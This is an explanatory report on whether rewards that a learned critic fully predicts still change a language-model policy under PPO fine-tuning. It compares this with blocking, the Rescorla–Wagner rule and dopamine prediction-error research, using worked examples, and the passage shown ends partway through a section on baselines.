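# Whether fully predicted rewards still shape learning in reinforcement fine-tuning with a learned critic

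## The training loop and three meanings of a fully predicted reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a pretrained language model by rewarding responses that the model generates. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Pretraining fits that distribution to existing text, and reinforcement fine-tuning shifts it towards responses that receive high scores. The scores may come from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better. They may also come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program's unit tests. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses or next tokens.

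Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for fine-tuning with a learned critic, trains the critic as a second network alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the policy will earn, and PPO updates the policy by the reward minus that estimate. A response that scores above the estimate becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the policy needs no update when the difference is zero. An accurate estimate does not guarantee a difference of zero, however, so the policy may still learn from a reward that the critic predicted. The idea that it would learn nothing resembles a finding about dopamine neurons in animals, which respond weakly to a reward that an earlier signal predicted.

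### One step of PPO

The loop has three stages, called generation, assessment and training in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). During generation, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The algorithm records each token and the probability the policy gave it, because the update will need those probabilities.

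Assessment starts with the reward. A reward model or automatic checker reads the complete response and returns a single number, but PPO works token by token and needs a reward at every token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe the usual construction. The last token receives the whole score. Every token, the last included, also carries a charge for departing from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement training:

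charge = β × log(policy's probability of the token ÷ reference model's probability of the token)

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalties. Averaged over the policy's own responses, they add up to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, hence the name KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, optimization can exploit flaws in the reward model and produce text that people like less. According to Lambert, many projects that train reasoning models on automatically checked answers now switch it off.

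The critic reads the same response and, at every position, estimates the value, which is the average reward the current policy would earn over all the ways it might continue from that point. Where a KL penalty applies, the value also includes the penalties still to come. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on critics for reasoning models, notes that the true value can't be computed for a real language model, so PPO trains a network to approximate it. In the set-up that *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes, developers start the critic from the same language model as the policy and give it an output layer that produces one number per position. Unlike the reward model, which scores finished responses and stays fixed throughout, the critic forecasts reward from unfinished responses and keeps training.

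Next comes the subtraction. For each token the algorithm computes a prediction error:

prediction error = reward received + value now expected − value expected a step earlier

If the critic estimates the expected reward at 0.5 before a token in a mathematical derivation and at 0.7 after it, and no score has arrived yet, the prediction error at that token is +0.2, ignoring the KL penalty. PPO combines the errors from this token and the following ones to estimate the advantage, which is how much better a response or token does than the expected reward at that point. Generalized advantage estimation, the formula for combining them, has a setting λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, only the token's own prediction error counts. When λ is 1 and later rewards aren't discounted, the usual choice for language models, the sum equals the total reward that followed minus the critic's estimate from before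 the token.

A baseline is a number that an algorithm subtracts from the reward before updating the policy. It can be the critic's estimate or, more simply, the average reward over a batch. Algorithms use baselines to make updates less noisy. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on which response or token the policy chose.

Training then changes both networks. For the policy, the algorithm takes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen token more probable, and multiplies it by the advantage. In symbols, where π is the policy's probability:

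change in the weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A negative advantage reverses the direction of the update. According to Lambert, practitioners commonly take one to four such gradient steps on the same batch before collecting new responses. PPO uses clipping to keep those steps from going too far. Once a token's probability has moved from its recorded value by more than a set fraction (20 per cent, for instance) in the direction of its advantage, that token stops contributing to the update.

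The critic has its own loss, the squared gap between its estimates and the returns in the batch, which is smallest when it predicts the average return. If responses to a prompt earn a reward of 1 eight times out of ten and 0 otherwise, the best estimate is 0.8, even though no response earns 0.8. The average also changes during training, because each policy update changes how often the policy earns the reward. Besta and colleagues therefore describe the critic as tracking a return that shifts with the policy, while the reward model keeps the objective fixed.

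Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, the policy generates several responses to one prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The algorithm subtracts this baseline from each response's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns that value to every token in the response. Dropping the critic saves a good deal of memory, and GRPO has become common in training reasoning models, though Besta and colleagues still consider PPO a viable option and point to VAPO, a reasoning-focused system that keeps the critic.

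### A prompt with two answers

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A earns a reward of 1, answer B earns 0, and the policy gives A with probability p. Each answer counts as a single action with a single reward. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses the same simplification for language models that respond once to a prompt. The example has no KL penalty.

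The value of this prompt is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so when p is 0.8, a perfect critic returns 0.8. The advantage is then 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 if the policy answers A and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 if it answers B. GRPO gets the same differences without a critic if a group of ten responses contains eight As. It then divides them by the group's standard deviation, 0.4, which gives +0.5 for each A and −2 for each B.

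So the critic in this example is exactly right, and neither answer produces a difference of zero.

### What "fully predicted" can mean

Someone who calls a reward fully predicted may have any of three situations in mind.

In one sense, a reward is fully predicted when the critic's estimate equals p, the average reward for the prompt. This is the case just described, and it is all the critic is trained to do. Similarly, a forecaster can be right that there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow without knowing whether it will rain.

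Another meaning is that every response the policy might give earns the same reward. This can happen because the checker accepts both answers, so that B also earns 1, or because p is so close to 1 that the policy almost never gives B, even though B would still earn 0. A prompt is saturated when practically every sampled response earns full reward. On such a prompt, knowing the average reward is nearly the same as knowing the individual reward. A KL penalty complicates this slightly, because two answers with equal scores can still incur different penalties.

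The remaining possibility is that the prediction depends on the response the policy chose, so it is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. Such a baseline is action-dependent because it uses the chosen response or token as well as what preceded it. In the extreme case, the baseline would be an exact copy of the reward model, and subtracting its score from the reward would leave zero for every answer, good or bad.

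In ordinary PPO, the estimate subtracted at each token is based only on the text before that token. This can be easy to miss because, towards the end of a long response, that text includes nearly the whole answer. Notation can also obscure it. For single-turn PPO, Murphy writes the baseline as a function of the prompt and the response together, although his general derivation allows it to depend only on the state before the action. At least one proposal deliberately makes the baseline depend on the action. The AI Alignment Forum post *mode collapse in rl may be fueled by the update equation* describes an update rule under which a fixed reward moves the policy by a fixed amount and then no further.

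In the two-answer example, the three readings give these prediction errors (worked here):

| What the prediction captures | Prediction | Error after A | Error after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average reward for the prompt, with p = 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| The same reward for both answers, with B now earning 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The reward of the answer chosen, with B earning 0 | 1 after A, 0 after B | 0 | 0 |

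The zeros in the last two rows have different causes. When both answers earn 1, the reward gives no reason to prefer either. When the prediction follows the chosen answer, A is still the better answer, but subtracting the prediction removes the evidence for it. Whether a fully predicted reward still shapes the policy therefore depends on the case, and an argument that holds for one case can't be applied to the others without further justification.

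### What "persist" can mean

A similar ambiguity affects the claim that a trained behaviour persists.

In the plainest sense, every trained behaviour persists, whatever the critic predicted during training, because the weights do not change once training stops. The critic is used in assessment and training, but never in generating responses. If the policy gave A with probability 0.99 on the last day of training, it will give A with the same probability a year later, for the same prompt and sampling settings.

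A stronger claim is that the behaviour survives further training. Developers often train a model in several stages, each changing the same weights. Later stages may use unrelated prompts, stop rewarding A, or reward B instead. The second case closely matches what psychologists call extinction, the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward stops. Prediction could matter during further training, though it cannot when the weights are frozen, because a critic that starts the new stage with its old estimates affects the first updates after the reward changes.

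Persistence can also mean that the behaviour generalizes to new situations, such as a reworded prompt, a prompt in another language, or the same choice in the middle of a longer task. Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on another. A policy might keep giving answer A through months of further training on other material and still give B when someone rewords the question.

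## Prediction errors in animal learning

The belief that a fully predicted reward teaches nothing comes from research on conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, comes before something important, such as food. Psychologists at first assumed that the two only had to occur close together in time for the animal to learn this. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin of McMaster University found a case in which the two repeatedly occur together but the animal learns almost nothing about the cue.

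### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) studied rats that pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a noise or a light came on for three minutes, followed by an electric shock whatever the rat did. Rats that had learned to expect the shock pressed less during the cue, so the drop in pressing measured the association between cue and shock. Kamin first trained rats thoroughly with one cue alone, then added the other cue so that both came before the same shock. When he later presented the added cue alone, these rats pressed about as much as usual, while rats that had been trained with both cues together from the start pressed far less. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because learning about the old cue blocks learning about the new one. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction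 errors*, it ruled out the view that closeness in time is enough for learning.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known explanation in 1972. Their rule gives each cue a number, its associative strength, and changes the number after every trial:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (reward received − summed strength of all cues present)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. Because the rule sums over all the cues present, a cue that already predicts the reward leaves little error to drive learning about any other cue. The full rule has separate terms for how noticeable the cue and the reward are, and the learning rate here replaces both.

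Suppose that a light comes before food worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and the light's strength starts at 0. After one trial the strength is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after twenty it is 0.988. The experimenter now adds a tone for ten trials, with the same food. A comparison animal gets the same ten trials with light and tone together, but no earlier training (worked here):

| | Light trained first | Light and tone from the start |
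|---|---|---|
| Strength of the light before the joint trials | 0.988 | 0 |
| Prediction error on the first joint trial | 0.012 | 1 |
| Strength of the light after ten joint trials | 0.994 | 0.497 |
| Strength of the tone after ten joint trials | 0.006 | 0.497 |

Both animals have heard the tone followed by food ten times, yet the tone is about eighty times stronger in the animal without earlier training. If the experimenter doubles the food when the tone first appears, the pre-trained animal's error on that trial jumps to about 1.01 and the tone ends near 0.5, as it does in the other animal. Animals do learn about the added cue when the amount of reward changes. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that they also learn about it when only the reward's sensory properties change, which is harder to explain if reward is a single number.

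Blocking might instead occur because the animal stops paying attention to a cue that adds no information. If so, the animal should be slow to learn about that cue later, even when it becomes informative. In experiments on conditioned blinking, rabbits learned about a previously blocked light as fast as rabbits that had never seen it. This result favours the error-correction account, at least for conditioned blinking.

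The rule treats each trial as a whole, so it can't account for when the reward arrives within a trial. It also doesn't explain latent inhibition, in which an animal is slower to learn about a cue after often meeting it with no consequence. Under the rule, those early trials had an error of zero and should not have affected later learning.

### From the reward back to the cue

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to events that unfold over time. Their temporal-difference rule replaces associative strength with a value, the total reward still to come from the present moment on. The error at each time step has the form that PPO uses for each token, with one addition:

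error = reward now + γ × value at the next step − value at this step

The addition is γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

The error is useful because the learner doesn't need to wait for the reward before correcting an earlier estimate. Take a light, a short wait and then a drop of juice. On the first trial the juice is a surprise, and the error raises the value of the moment just before it. On later trials, reaching that moment is itself better than expected, which raises the value of the moment before, and so on back to the light. The process stops there if the light comes on at unpredictable times, because nothing earlier foretells it. With γ set to 1 and juice worth 1, the errors are as follows (worked here):

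| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| Fully trained, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| Fully trained, juice omitted | +1 | −1 |

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow this pattern. These neurons release the chemical dopamine widely in the brain, including in areas that control movement and motivation. In one task they discussed, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the recorded neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would normally have arrived, more than a second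 after the light.

That dip is hard to explain as a response to anything in the room, since nothing happened at that moment. The neurons' activity must reflect when the reward was due. However, only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons responded in any one type of test. The recordings showed that firing matched a formula, but they could not show that firing causes learning. They also did not separate the effects of prediction from the effects of pairing a cue with juice, because prediction increases with repeated pairing in ordinary training.

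### Testing blocking in dopamine neurons

Blocking separates the effect of pairing from the effect of prediction error, since two cues can be paired with reward equally often but have very different errors. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) used a blocking design in monkeys. In the first stage, juice followed picture A and nothing followed picture B. The experimenters then showed picture X alongside A and picture Y alongside B, and gave juice equally often after both pairs. Because A already predicted the juice, the juice was a surprise only after B and Y. Finally, they showed X and Y alone and measured how long the monkeys licked at the juice spout in anticipation.

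The median was 0 milliseconds after X and 323 after Y. Eye-tracking confirmed that the monkeys had looked at X, so they had not missed it. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not to X, and none responded only to X. When no juice came, activity dipped in 30 neurons after Y and in one after X, as expected if only Y had come to predict juice.

The results are clearer for licking than for individual neurons. Sixteen neurons responded to both pictures, ten of them about equally. Waelti and colleagues suspected that these cells were reacting to the resemblance between pictures, because thirteen of them had also responded to B before it was ever followed by juice. The difference in prediction errors during training was also imperfect. In the early joint trials, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the surprising juice after B and Y, but 9 of the 38 also responded to the supposedly predicted juice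 after A and X. Still, rewards that produced a smaller dopamine response led to much less learning.

In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether the dopamine response causes learning by producing it artificially in rats. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light delivered through a fibre in the brain. The experiment again used the blocking design, in which the reward after the added cue is fully predicted, so the rats should learn little about that cue. The researchers activated the dopamine neurons just as the reward arrived, to imitate the missing prediction error. The rats then learned about the added cue, which continued to prompt them to seek the reward long afterwards.

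Later experimenters tested whether the stimulation had undone blocking only because it was pleasant and so made the rats' reward larger, as doubling the food would. They gave the same natural reward and the same stimulation in both stages of a blocking experiment. If stimulation only added to the reward, the old cue would come to predict the larger reward and would block learning about the new cue as usual. If stimulation acts as an error, it should produce learning every time, however familiar it has become. The animals learned about the new cue, as they should if stimulation acts as an error.

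Researchers have also produced negative errors. Suppose a light and a tone have each reached a strength of 1 in separate training. Presented together, they predict a reward of 2. If the usual reward of 1 arrives, the error is −1 and both cues lose strength. Animals show this effect, called overexpectation, even though the reward never stops. In a variant of the experiment, briefly silencing rats' dopamine neurons at the time of reward produced the same kind of loss.

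### Behaviour after the reward has become expected

When the prediction error is zero, the association does not change, but the reward may still be needed to maintain it. Schultz and colleagues included maintaining well-established behaviour among the functions of reward. If a fully trained animal stops receiving the reward, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the learning rate used above, lowers the cue's strength from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and so on towards 0, which is how the rule explains extinction. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* lists preventing extinction among the effects of stimulating dopamine neurons. This is consistent with the rule, because stimulation can cancel the negative error that an omitted reward would produce.

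Pavlov found that an extinguished response partly returns after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. The response can also return when the animal leaves the place where extinction took place, or when it receives the reward again without the cue. Animals often relearn an extinguished response faster than they learned it the first time. If extinction only undid the original learning, we wouldn't expect these effects. Most researchers conclude that extinction leaves much of the original learning intact and adds something new, roughly that the cue no longer means food here and now. A single number for each cue can't represent both the original learning and the new learning.

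Intermittent reward causes a different problem for the rule. Animals rewarded on only some trials usually keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded on every trial. The simple rule gives the opposite result, as our calculation below shows. With a reward on half the trials, the cue's strength settles around 0.5 instead of 1. If responding ends when the strength falls below 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.2, it takes eleven unrewarded trials to end from a strength of 1, but only eight from 0.5.

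One explanation is that animals trained with intermittent rewards find it harder to notice a change, since unrewarded trials were always part of their training. Another is that they have learned to continue after an unrewarded trial because doing so often led to a reward later. Both explanations require the animal to have learned something about the pattern of rewards as well as their average. The behaviour can therefore persist for different lengths of time in the two groups even when both predict the average reward exactly.

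Another test changes the reward's value after training. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned 100 pellets and others 500. He then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets by following them with an injection that causes nausea, and tested all the rats with the lever but no pellets. The aversion reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but made little difference in those that had earned 500. Psychologists call a response a habit if it continues when the animal no longer wants the outcome, and goal-directed if it changes.

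The additional 400 pellets can hardly have surprised the rats, and they need not have increased pressing. But the rats' behaviour had changed in a way that showed only when the pellets lost their appeal. So either small reward prediction errors were still accumulating, or the rats were learning by some other means. Adams's experiment alone doesn't show which.

The claim that more rewarded repetitions turn an action into a habit has weaker support in humans than in rats. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make human participants less sensitive to a loss in the outcome's value. People certainly have habits, but a few laboratory sessions are a poor substitute for years of taking the same route to work, so the effect may still appear in people with longer training.

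### Learning from repetition

If habits grow during a period when rewards are already predictable, repetition itself might strengthen them. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, tested one such mechanism in mice. Earlier models of habit had suggested that dopamine might carry an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action:

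action prediction error = 1 for the action taken − predicted probability of that action

If a mouse turns left when the prediction for turning left was 0.6, the prediction error is 0.4, whether or not the mouse then receives a reward. If the mouse uses this error to update the prediction, each left turn strengthens the association between that situation and turning left, and the error shrinks. Greenstreet and colleagues call this learning value-free because the reward is not used to calculate the error.

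Mice in the experiment heard a burst of tones, then went to a left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The experimenters measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a deep brain region that receives input from the hearing areas. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The rise shrank as the mice learned the task, and was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the movement was familiar. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to it. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction errors in the usual way.

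The argument that this dopamine teaches the mice rests on interventions. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail slowed learning and lowered the level the mice eventually reached. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail during a choice made the mice increasingly likely to choose the same side after similar sounds as the session went on. It did not bias their choice on the stimulated trial, and stimulation when the outcome arrived had no effect. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation, so it probably did not work as a reward.

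Repeating past choices doesn't reveal which choice is correct. In a computer model by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random. When paired with a learner that used reward prediction errors, it sped up learning once choices had become fairly consistent, and it could later take over the task. The takeover depended on an added assumption that the reward-based associations between sounds and actions fade when reward errors are low. Experiments in mice gave some support to this sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail had little effect early in training and began to disturb choices consistently only after the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

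This would explain why a habit can outlast the value of its reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite earlier work in monkeys, which found that associations in the corresponding region lasted more than 100 days without reward. But applying the mouse results to habits relies on models of habit. The group also excluded dopamine measurements from eight mice whose recording sites responded to reward, because the tail had not shown such responses before. They imaged six of those brains to confirm that the fibres had missed the region. Excluding the mice is reasonable if the fibres did miss, but the claim that dopamine in the region does not respond to reward then depends partly on where one draws the region's border. Greenstreet and colleagues also found, as other laboratories have, that dopamine in this region responds to threats. How the two roles fit together is still unknown.

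### Disputes over what dopamine conveys

The action prediction error is one of several findings that don't fit the 1997 account, in which dopamine broadcasts a single number about reward. Dudhabhate and Costa place the clearest reward prediction errors in one pathway, from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons that project elsewhere often behave differently. This narrows the original claim without refuting it, since Schultz and colleagues had reported that some of the neurons they recorded didn't follow the pattern.

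A more direct difficulty came in 2013, when researchers found that dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as the animals approach a reward they fully expect. Under the textbook temporal-difference rule, dopamine should stay flat between the cue and an expected reward. Some researchers read the climb as a measure of motivation, or of value itself. Others have shown that it can still be a prediction error. If value rises increasingly steeply towards the goal, each step adds more value than discounting offsets. Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine*, derive the climb from the animal's uncertainty about its distance from the reward. They show that as the animal corrects its estimate using what it sees along the way, the corrections produce rising errors even if its estimates are unbiased. These explanations keep the rule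 viable but make it harder to test, because flat and rising dopamine signals can now both count as prediction errors.

Several groups dispute that the errors are about reward value at all. Dopamine neurons respond when an animal expects one flavour of reward and gets another that it likes equally well. In Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, rats first learned that one neutral cue came before another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum matched errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. An animal can therefore predict correctly how much reward is coming and still make an error about what comes with it. This helps explain why changing the reward's flavour undoes blocking.

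In stimulation experiments such as the one by Steinberg and colleagues, rats may seek a reward after a cue because the cue has become valuable in itself or because it brings the reward to mind. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments designed to separate these explanations. The experimenters activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related, with and without reward. The cues became linked to whatever followed them, whether a reward or another neutral cue, but did not acquire value of their own. If this holds generally, stimulating dopamine neurons does restore learning in a blocking experiment, but the animal learns what follows the cue rather than just how valuable the cue is.

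In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and Floeder (2022) propose replacing forward prediction with backward learning. After a reward, animals work out which earlier events tend to come before it. Dopamine, in their account, marks events whose causes are worth learning. This account directly competes with reward prediction error. Most other proposals keep the error but expand what the brain predicts, for example by giving different dopamine neurons their own value estimates or by adding predictions about which event follows which.

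The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a field still divided over whether to modify the theory or abandon it. Dudhabhate and Costa expect one or the other to happen. Kamin's result holds either way, because blocking is an observation about behaviour that several theories besides the temporal-difference rule can explain. It is uncertain whether dopamine signals the exact quantity that a machine's critic computes, and any argument about language models that relies on this claim is uncertain too.

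### Predictions and choices

The Rescorla–Wagner and temporal-difference rules both update a prediction of future outcomes. Explaining behaviour with them requires a further assumption about how predictions affect actions, for instance that an animal licks more when it expects more juice. Once the prediction is accurate, learning stops, and so the behaviour stops changing. This account suits the blocking experiments because the animals' actions did not affect the outcome. Kamin's rats got the shock whether or not they pressed the bar, and Waelti and colleagues' monkeys got the juice whether or not they licked.

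Policy-gradient updates, such as those PPO makes to a language model, change the probability of a choice directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that such methods still need an estimate of value to learn, though they don't consult a stored one to act. The division between animals and machines is not absolute, because some recent models describe even classical conditioning as learning a policy directly. An action prediction error also changes choices directly, but ordinary PPO has no counterpart to it, since repeating an answer with zero advantage does not make that answer more likely.

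In the earlier prompt with two answers, the errors were +0.2 after A, which the policy gives 80 per cent of the time, and −0.8 after B. Four small upward corrections balance one large downward correction, so on average the critic's estimate does not change. Both errors, however, make the policy more likely to give A. The positive error does this directly, and the negative error does it by making B, the only other answer, less likely.

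## What subtracting the critic's prediction does to the policy update

In the two-answer example, both errors favour A because PPO multiplies each error by a direction before updating the policy, and the directions for A and B are opposite. The products can therefore have a nonzero average even when the errors average to zero.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, R(y) the reward for that response, and b the baseline. The weights have to move in the direction ∇ log π(y) to make y more probable. Since the policy gives some responses more often than others, the average update weights each response by its probability:

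average update = sum over all y of π(y) × (R(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y)

The baseline's share of this sum is −b times the sum of π(y) × ∇ log π(y). Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard proof that this share is zero:

1. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so π(y) × ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y).
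2. Adding up the gradients of all the probabilities gives the gradient of their sum.
3. The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

A higher baseline pushes down the probability of every response, but these probabilities can't all fall at once, so the pushes cancel on average.

The proof moves b outside the sum, which is valid only if b is the same for every response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that, for language models, the baseline must be independent of the sampled response given the prompt, or the average update will be biased. An ordinary critic meets this condition at every token, but an action-dependent baseline does not.

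The proof doesn't require the baseline to be accurate. The average update would be the same if the baseline were 0, 0.8, −50 or a number drawn at random beforehand. A critic therefore can't remove or add to the average learning signal, however well or badly it predicts rewards.

GRPO slightly violates the condition because the group's average reward includes the reward of the response being assessed. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this does little harm. With G responses in the group, subtracting the full average gives (G − 1)/G times the update that would result from subtracting the average reward of the other responses. For a group of ten, the update is 10 per cent smaller, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset. This result applies to the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

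### The two-answer example in numbers

Suppose the policy in the two-answer example has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of A. If p is still the probability of A, the log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The direction ∇ log π is then 1 − p after answer A and −p after answer B.

Without a baseline, A changes the log-odds by 1 × (1 − p), and B changes nothing because its reward is 0. A perfect critic predicts p, so the advantage is 1 − p after A and −p after B. Multiplying each advantage by its direction gives changes of (1 − p)² and p², both positive. The averages are:

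no baseline: p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − p)

perfect critic: p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

For three values of p, the changes in the log-odds are as follows, before multiplying by the learning rate (worked here):

| p | No baseline, after A | No baseline, after B | Perfect critic, after A | Perfect critic, after B | Average in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
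| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |

The average update shrinks during training because the policy varies less between its two answers, as measured by p(1 − p). Once the policy almost always gives A, few comparisons between A and B remain, and there is little probability left to move from B to A. The critic's errors usually shrink over the same period, but better prediction doesn't cause the smaller updates. In the table, the critic is already perfect at p = 0.5, where the average update is largest. At p = 0.99 the average update is 25 times smaller, and it is just as small with no critic.

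Starting with a perfect critic does not reduce what the policy has to learn, whereas an animal that started with a perfect prediction would have nothing to learn under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The critic changes which answers the average update comes from. Without a baseline, all of it comes from steps where the policy gives A. With a perfect critic, a fraction p of it comes from steps where the policy gives B. At p = 0.99, the policy typically gives A, as the critic expects, and the log-odds of A rise by 0.0001. In one step out of a hundred, the policy gives B, and the log-odds of A rise by 0.98. Someone who looked only at the typical steps would therefore wrongly conclude that the predicted reward has almost no effect on learning.

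The learning signal can also be uneven across batches, which an average doesn't show. If each batch has ten responses to the prompt and p = 0.99, about nine batches out of ten contain no B. With a group average as the baseline, those batches produce no update from the reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a group of N responses from a nearly perfect policy has about an N(1 − p) chance of producing any update.

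### Surprise and signal

Han and Hu write the average update as a covariance between the reward and the direction ∇ log π. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent. So the reward changes the policy on average only if it depends on the response, regardless of whether anyone could have predicted the reward.

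Suppose every response earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contains. The critic's best estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, however long the critic trains. But every response has the same average reward, so the upward and downward pushes on each one cancel and the average update is zero.

In the original example, where A always earns 1 and B never does, a perfect critic's average squared error and the average policy update both equal p(1 − p), so it is easy to confuse surprise with learning signal. The two differ once the reward for a given answer is random. If A earns 1 with probability 0.6, B earns 1 with probability 0.5, and the policy gives each answer half the time, the average squared error is 0.2475, almost as high as for a coin flip. The average update is only 0.025, a tenth of what it was in the original example with the same policy (calculated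 for this report).

Random rewards can still change the policy in any one run, even when their average effect is zero, because the individual updates need not cancel. Real algorithms also differ from the formula in the proof. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained with GRPO on coin-flip rewards. They prove that the advantages are symmetric around zero, so the simple formula predicts no change in the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Entropy still changed in their experiments, and they attribute the fall to clipping.

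When a token is already very likely, clipping can stop its probability from falling further but not from rising. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.9, a 20 per cent limit puts the lower bound at 0.72 and the upper bound at 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this bias towards likely tokens explains why Qwen models improved on the mathematics test MATH-500 after training on random rewards. According to this account, the models had seen the test problems in pretraining, and the bias helped bring out memorized answers.

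Chen and colleagues disagree about the cause. They report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, where they think memorization is a less likely explanation, and they calculate that the clipping bias is too weak to be a useful learning signal. They also cite another group that found random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. The dispute over the test scores is unresolved, but neither side claims that random rewards contain information about which answers are correct.

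### Noise, and why it is only part of the story

Textbooks usually justify baselines as a way to reduce noise in the updates. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 11 and answer B a score of 10, and the policy chooses A with probability p = 0.5. The scores differ by 1, so the average update to the log-odds of A is 0.25 with or without a baseline. Without one, the log-odds rise by 5.5 after A and fall by 5 after B. With a perfect critic, which predicts 10.5, they rise by 0.25 after either answer (calculated for this report). Subtracting the prediction removes the large constant shared by both scores, which would otherwise obscure the small difference between them.

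The critic's estimate isn't always the least noisy baseline. Lehmann derives the value as the best baseline by treating the size of the reward as unrelated to the size of the direction vector, which is an approximation. In the two-answer example with rewards of 1 and 0, the variance of the update with baseline b is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)². This is zero when b equals 1 − p, the probability of the wrong answer, B. At p = 0.9 the least noisy baseline is therefore 0.1. A perfect critic predicts 0.9, which makes the variance 64 times as large as with no baseline (worked here), because B is rare and the critic turns each B into a very large correction.

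The mismatch may be large in language models too. Han and Hu point out that the direction vector grows with the length of the response, and that length often correlates with reward. The average reward can then be far from the baseline that minimizes noise. If reducing noise were a baseline's only purpose, this would be a strong reason to replace the critic's estimate.

### Baselines that commit a policy early or late

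Two baselines with the same average update, and even the same variance, can lead to different final policies because the policy generates its own training data. An update that makes an answer more likely also makes that answer more common in later training data and the alternatives less common.

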